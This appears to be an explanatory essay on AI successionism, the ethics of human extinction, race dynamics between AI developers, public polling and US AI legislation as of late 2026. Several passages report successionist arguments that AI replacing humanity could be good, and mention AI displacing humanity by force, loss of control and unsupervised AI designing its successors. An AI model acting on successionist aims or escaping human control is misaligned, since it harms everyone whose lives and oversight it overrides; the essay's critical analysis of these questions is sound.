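An AI could give the same reply on its own behalf, so Samuel's argument doesn't show that people matter more than AIs. It does remove the idea that people have a duty to give up their place for the universe's sake. Samuel also rejects the view that people should stay as they are, because *Homo sapiens* has always changed itself. Farming altered even the shape of human jaws. She wants a humanism that helps people judge which changes are worth making, and this leaves room for some kinds of merging.

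People who exist now have another claim that possible AIs don't have, because replacing them would cut short their plans and their relationships with friends and children. An AI that nobody has built loses nothing if nobody builds it. Bostrom used this person-affecting view to argue for an early launch, and here it counts heavily against succession. It gives a much stronger reason to protect people alive today than to preserve the species, though, because it gives no reason to create new people.

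The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. People who love singing, jokes or family dinners therefore have a reason to want there to be people in 500 years. If AI sang, that might satisfy those who value the songs themselves, but not those who value people singing them.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a position between the two camps. They think people collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be saved from extinction. But if a virus or climate change were about to wipe out humanity anyway, a successor might preserve that value and pass it on. Accepting a successor when extinction is unavoidable is very different from ending humanity because the successor would make better use of the world.

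*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, explains the view's popularity psychologically. People who build AI but fear it may end humanity can relieve the tension by deciding that this would be good. The essay quotes Faggella's remark that dumb apes forever would be a "dumbass ending for earth life". The explanation is plausible for some people, but it doesn't show whether their arguments are sound.

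### Where the views on extinction part

Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the attention to successionism misses a larger group. Successionists would let AIs built from scratch replace humanity. The larger group wants transformed humans, enhanced or uploaded, to take over, and many of its members strongly object to the successionists' plan. Torres puts Altman, who hopes to be uploaded, in this larger group. Biological humans might disappear in both cases.

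The distinction matters more than Torres allows because it can determine whether individuals survive. If AI displaced humanity by force, everyone would die on any theory of identity. If everyone chose slow replacement, nobody would die on the psychological view and more than eight billion people would die on Olson's, though the world would look the same whichever view was correct.

Ethicists give three main answers to the further question of whether extinction would be bad. On **equivalence views**, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. If AI killed everyone, it would be the worst crime in history because of the suffering and the lives cut short, but the absence of future people would not make it any worse. If every couple freely chose to have one child, the population would halve each generation and disappear in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, and on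 these views nobody would have done anything wrong.

**Further-loss views** also count what would be lost if humanity no longer existed. Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everybody. The remaining 1 percent would be 82 million people today. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing.

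If a civilisation of happy, conscious AIs carried on after his second war, people who hold further-loss views would disagree about how much had been lost, although they agreed about the original case. The AIs might make up for a loss of future wellbeing many times over, but they would make up for only some of the loss of human music, friendship and history, or none of it. People who want to prevent "human extinction" can therefore mean quite different things by it. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which favours the view that the AIs could make up for the loss. Hendrycks notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes used a separate term, "hx-risk", for threats to humans in particular.

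**Pro-extinctionist views** hold that it would be better if there were no people. Most of their defenders condemn killing and want people to stop having children instead. Successionists often want more conscious life, though they can sound like pro-extinctionists. The philosopher David Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm, so for him 10<sup>58</sup> new conscious minds would be a catastrophe. Faggella wants as much conscious life as possible, and his argument amounts to a further-loss view that doesn't count the loss of the species.

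Torres also doubts the coexistence view, which accepts the new beings but aims to keep the old ones too. Torres argues that people would be useless to their successors and would use up resources the successors wanted. This is a fair worry about an indifferent AI, but it is less convincing about people who had enhanced themselves, at least in the first generations, because many of them would have parents, friends or children who had refused enhancement. Their affection might still fade within their lifetimes. If their minds changed by even 1 percent a month, very little of the person who had loved those friends and relatives would be left after fifty years.

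## Whether humanity can choose, and who would decide

People who want to ban superintelligence, speed it up or bargain with it all assume that somebody can choose what happens. Many of the people building it disagree. The AI company employee Teslo quotes said casually that nobody could stop it any more. If he is right, whether stopping would be wise has little practical importance.

### Why it might be too late to choose

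His view doesn't require anyone to be reckless. Companies in at least two countries are competing to build the most capable AI, and each knows that if it stopped, the others would benefit. The winner might gain more wealth and military power than anyone has ever had. Restraint also fails if even one developer goes ahead. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

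Knowledge also spreads. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its makers left out viruses that infect people, but they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks other users could easily train it on the missing viruses. He also cites researchers who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. He thinks better safeguards wouldn't solve this, because the knowledge people use to make a virus useful for gene therapy can also help them make one deadlier.

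Nielsen still rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course. The number of possible technologies grows exponentially as knowledge advances, so people will never invent most of them, and their institutions affect which ones they do. This argument is good for technologies in general but weaker for superintelligence, because several rich companies are already trying to build it.

A better reason to doubt that superintelligence is inevitable is that so few organisations can build it. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a race between a handful of massive private companies. A handful of companies can agree to stop much more easily than thousands can, and if they did, everyone else would have fewer new methods and models to copy.

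### Two developers

A made-up example shows how developers could end up in a race that none of them wants. Suppose there are two, A and B, and each can race or hold back. If both hold back, they build superintelligence together, slowly and safely, and each gets a result worth 60. If either races, there is a 20 percent risk that everyone dies, an outcome worth 0 to each. If nobody dies, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. A developer that races alone always wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

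| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 16, B gets 80 |
| **A races** | A gets 80, B gets 16 | A gets 48, B gets 48 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (80 against 60) or races (48 against 16). B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 48 each, although both would have preferred the 60 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

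Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. Both positions make sense in the example. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. O'Sullivan's suspicion that talk of inevitability serves the companies could also be true.

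**Verification** changes the result because a developer that catches its rival cheating can join the race. Suppose developers A and B have agreed to hold back, but A cheats. If B notices in time, A gets 48 instead of 80. Cheating is therefore worth less than 60 on average if B has more than a 62.5 percent chance of noticing in time.

**Penalties** make up for weaker verification. If A also loses 50 whenever B catches it racing, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. A penalty of more than 32 that always applied would make holding back the better choice even if the rival raced. But somebody has to impose the penalty before the race is over, since a company or country with a superintelligence might be too powerful to punish.

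**A changed view of the risk** can give a developer reason to hold back, but only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Suppose both developers come to believe that a race carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. Racing alone is then worth only 50, so neither wants to race against a rival that holds back. (In this example, that becomes true once the risk passes 40 percent.) But if B races anyway, A gets 30 by racing and 10 by holding back. A should therefore hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will do the same.

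Fear alone might not end the race, then, but it would make an agreement much easier to keep. A developer might even stay out of a race that had already started if its entry would raise the risk enough, which in the example means from 50 percent to more than 83 percent. Both developers also have to believe in the danger, because one that put the risk at 5 percent would value racing alone at 95.

### Precedents for restraint

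Human reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent, because nobody is known to have cloned a person. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, after 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban the cloning of people, and a non-binding United Nations declaration in 2005 called on all countries to do so.

As with superintelligence, scientists in several countries had the skills to pursue human cloning, and critics thought somebody was bound to do it. The big difference is that cloning people gives a country no military or economic advantage, so its rivals have no reason to follow. Cloning shows that people can leave a technology unused, but it is weak evidence that they would do so while a competitor was gaining from it.

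Nuclear test bans are a harder case, because the two sides were enemies and the weapons mattered to both. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Nielsen describes how the American government at first denied that the fallout had harmed the Marshall Islanders. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, published a paper that proved the government wrong. He later led the Pugwash conferences, which Nielsen credits with helping to make the nuclear treaties possible.

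In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because other countries could mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake, and the three couldn't agree on inspections. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, but North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

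Like an atmospheric nuclear test, an AI data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and its chips come from very few factories. A better algorithm is more like a small underground test, because people outside the laboratory might not notice it. The 1963 test ban treaty also required much less than a ban on superintelligence would. Countries could keep and improve their nuclear weapons, and the number of warheads in the world roughly doubled over the next quarter of a century. A ban on superintelligence would require everyone to give up the technology itself, and companies would lose the money they earn while working towards it.

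The 1972 ban on biological weapons required countries to give up the weapons entirely, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for about twenty years.

### One decision or many

People are likely to settle the question of superintelligence through many separate choices rather than a single vote. A company trains a larger model, an investor pays for it, a town approves a data centre, and an employer buys its staff an AI assistant, but hardly any of the people involved think they are deciding humanity's future.

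Small risks can add up. A board that refuses any step with more than a 1 percent risk of losing control of AI would still approve a hundred steps that each carry a half percent risk, and together those steps would carry a 39 percent risk. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that "key decision-making across global society could be transferred from humans to machines". Under gradual disempowerment, this transfer would also happen through small steps.

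Nielsen also thinks no single decision could make a civilisation safe. New technology keeps creating new dangers, so people have to solve the alignment problem repeatedly. If AI replaced humanity, he says, it would face the same problem with its own successors.

Refusing to build superintelligence is harder than it sounds, because the refusal has to hold every year and a single failure ends it. A ban with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has less than an even chance of lasting fourteen years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, which shows that restraint can last much longer than that. But luck helped, since Nielsen notes that on at least two occasions a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

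People may still be able to control the result even though it depends on many decisions. Nobody decides how many people will die on the roads each year, but speed limits change the number. A few decisions about AI also matter far more than the rest. Developers can't recall a model once they have released it for anyone to download, and a company that lets AI design its successors without supervision may not be able to take back control.

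### What the public says

The Future of Life Institute released a poll together with its Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Before answering, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI". They were told that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

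When the firm asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64 percent of respondents said either never or only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. In its press release, the institute says 64 percent want to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but that figure includes the 30 percent of respondents who said never.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also says that only 5 percent support the status quo, by which it means the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". About 11 percent more wanted development to proceed through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo.

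Among respondents, 66 percent thought the risk of human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 58 percent thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it. Two-thirds expected somebody to build it anyway.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, conducted it from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

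The answer options a poll offers affect some results more than others. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was moving too fast, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC survey. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, and only 19 percent thought the pace was about right, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC survey. The finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast therefore looks reliable, but some of those who call the pace "about right" may have no opinion. YouGov (2026) also found majorities in both parties, but its figure for Republicans was 66 percent, 12 points higher than AP-NORC's.

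Offering a middle option changes poll results more. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll that the Future of Life Institute cites, 44 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, and 38 percent thought it would do more good than harm. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Another 39 percent said it does more harm, so at most 9 percent said it does more good. Much of the support for AI in the first poll may have been weak.

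Small changes in a question can also change its meaning. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but people who welcomed that speed could have given the same answer. Wording can affect support for a pause too. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research when the wording was neutral, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions.

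For several years, Pew has asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". The share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, to 52 percent in June 2026, with almost all of the increase happening by 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In June 2026, Pew also asked how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader" in developing AI. Only 43 percent said it was extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, 2026), so fear of losing an AI race seems to be less common among voters than in Washington.

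All these polls covered only Americans, and their questions were much more about priorities and feelings than about what people would give up. Someone who wants a pause might change their mind on learning that it could delay a treatment they need.

### What governments have done

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

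In terms of the two-developer example, the leaders said they would prefer to hold back in some ways, but they announced no inspections or penalties. Axios says the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. That channel might become a small first step towards verification.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for frontier AI, the most capable systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* says that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. The existing laws come from the states. The table draws on accounts of them by The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

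| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 |
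| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws would help outsiders learn what companies are doing, but none of them bans building superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting a government slow its development, but most of the Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. METR's time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time if they kept growing at their recent pace.

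### Facts, forecasts and values

Research might bring people together if they disagree about superintelligence because they have different information, but if they want different things, they will have to bargain or vote. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to separate these two causes of disagreement. They used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. The models then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists' and identified the basic points on which they conflicted.

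Of these points about existential risk, 40 percent concerned causes, such as whether good AIs could restrain a bad one. Another 26 percent were forecasts, and 19 percent were about current facts. Only 11 percent concerned values, and most of the rest were about definitions.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual improvement and thinks people's own AI assistants will block harmful persuasion much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because software that keeps changing itself would have to avoid serious errors for a hundred years or more.

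Disputes about jobs were similar, and almost half of the basic disagreements in them were about forecasts. Values mattered more in disputes about AI companions. Measuring loneliness can't settle whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship.

These results probably understate how much values matter in the choice about superintelligence. The podcast's guests were mostly discussing how dangerous AI is, and two people who agree that the risk is 10 percent can still disagree about whether to take it. Successionists and their critics could agree on every forecast and still disagree. Speakers also left over 40 percent of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues answer that two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months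 also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

### Who has a right to decide

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five possibilities for who decides: one AI, a few laboratories, one capital, two capitals or billions of people. The laboratories now make most of the decisions. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites a Stanford report's finding that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

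**Companies** know the most about their systems and pay for them. That gives them a good claim to choose their products, but not how much danger other people should face. Nielsen points out that markets supply safety well when failures hurt customers immediately. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because crashes are bad for business. Markets do much worse when the harm arrives late or falls on somebody else, as with asbestos and air pollution.

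Using a chatbot isn't agreeing to superintelligence, though a company might answer that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use its AI. Daly describes realising that she could choose which stories to read on a screen without knowing why those stories had appeared there. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite saying they respect democracy. OpenAI has itself called for democratic processes to make the key decisions.

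Governments can enforce a decision, and some of them answer to voters. But the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's people. Even if the American and Chinese governments represented their citizens perfectly, an agreement between them would leave out almost four-fifths of the people at risk. Governments may also be racing to build superintelligence themselves.

Voters are the best judges of how much risk they are willing to take, but not of how large the risk is. In the Bryson Gillette poll, scientific organisations and government regulators were among the most popular choices to decide on superhuman AI, while technology companies came fourth. Scientists could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 5 percent chance is acceptable. Parliaments could make that decision using scientists' estimates, though this would require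 scientists to agree on them.

**Everyone exposed to the risk** has the most basic claim to decide, because they could lose their lives. Requiring each person's consent would amount to a ban, as Haggstrom accepts, and societies don't usually require it. People live near nuclear power stations they voted against, but regulators keep the risk very low. Under the American nuclear regulator's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, or about one in two million a year. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade averages more than 1 percent a year, which is at least 20,000 times higher.

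Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. The people Bostrom worries about, who might die during a delay, have a strong claim to a say in its length and to more spending on ordinary medicine in the meantime. It is much harder to see how they could have a right to risk the lives of people who would rather wait.
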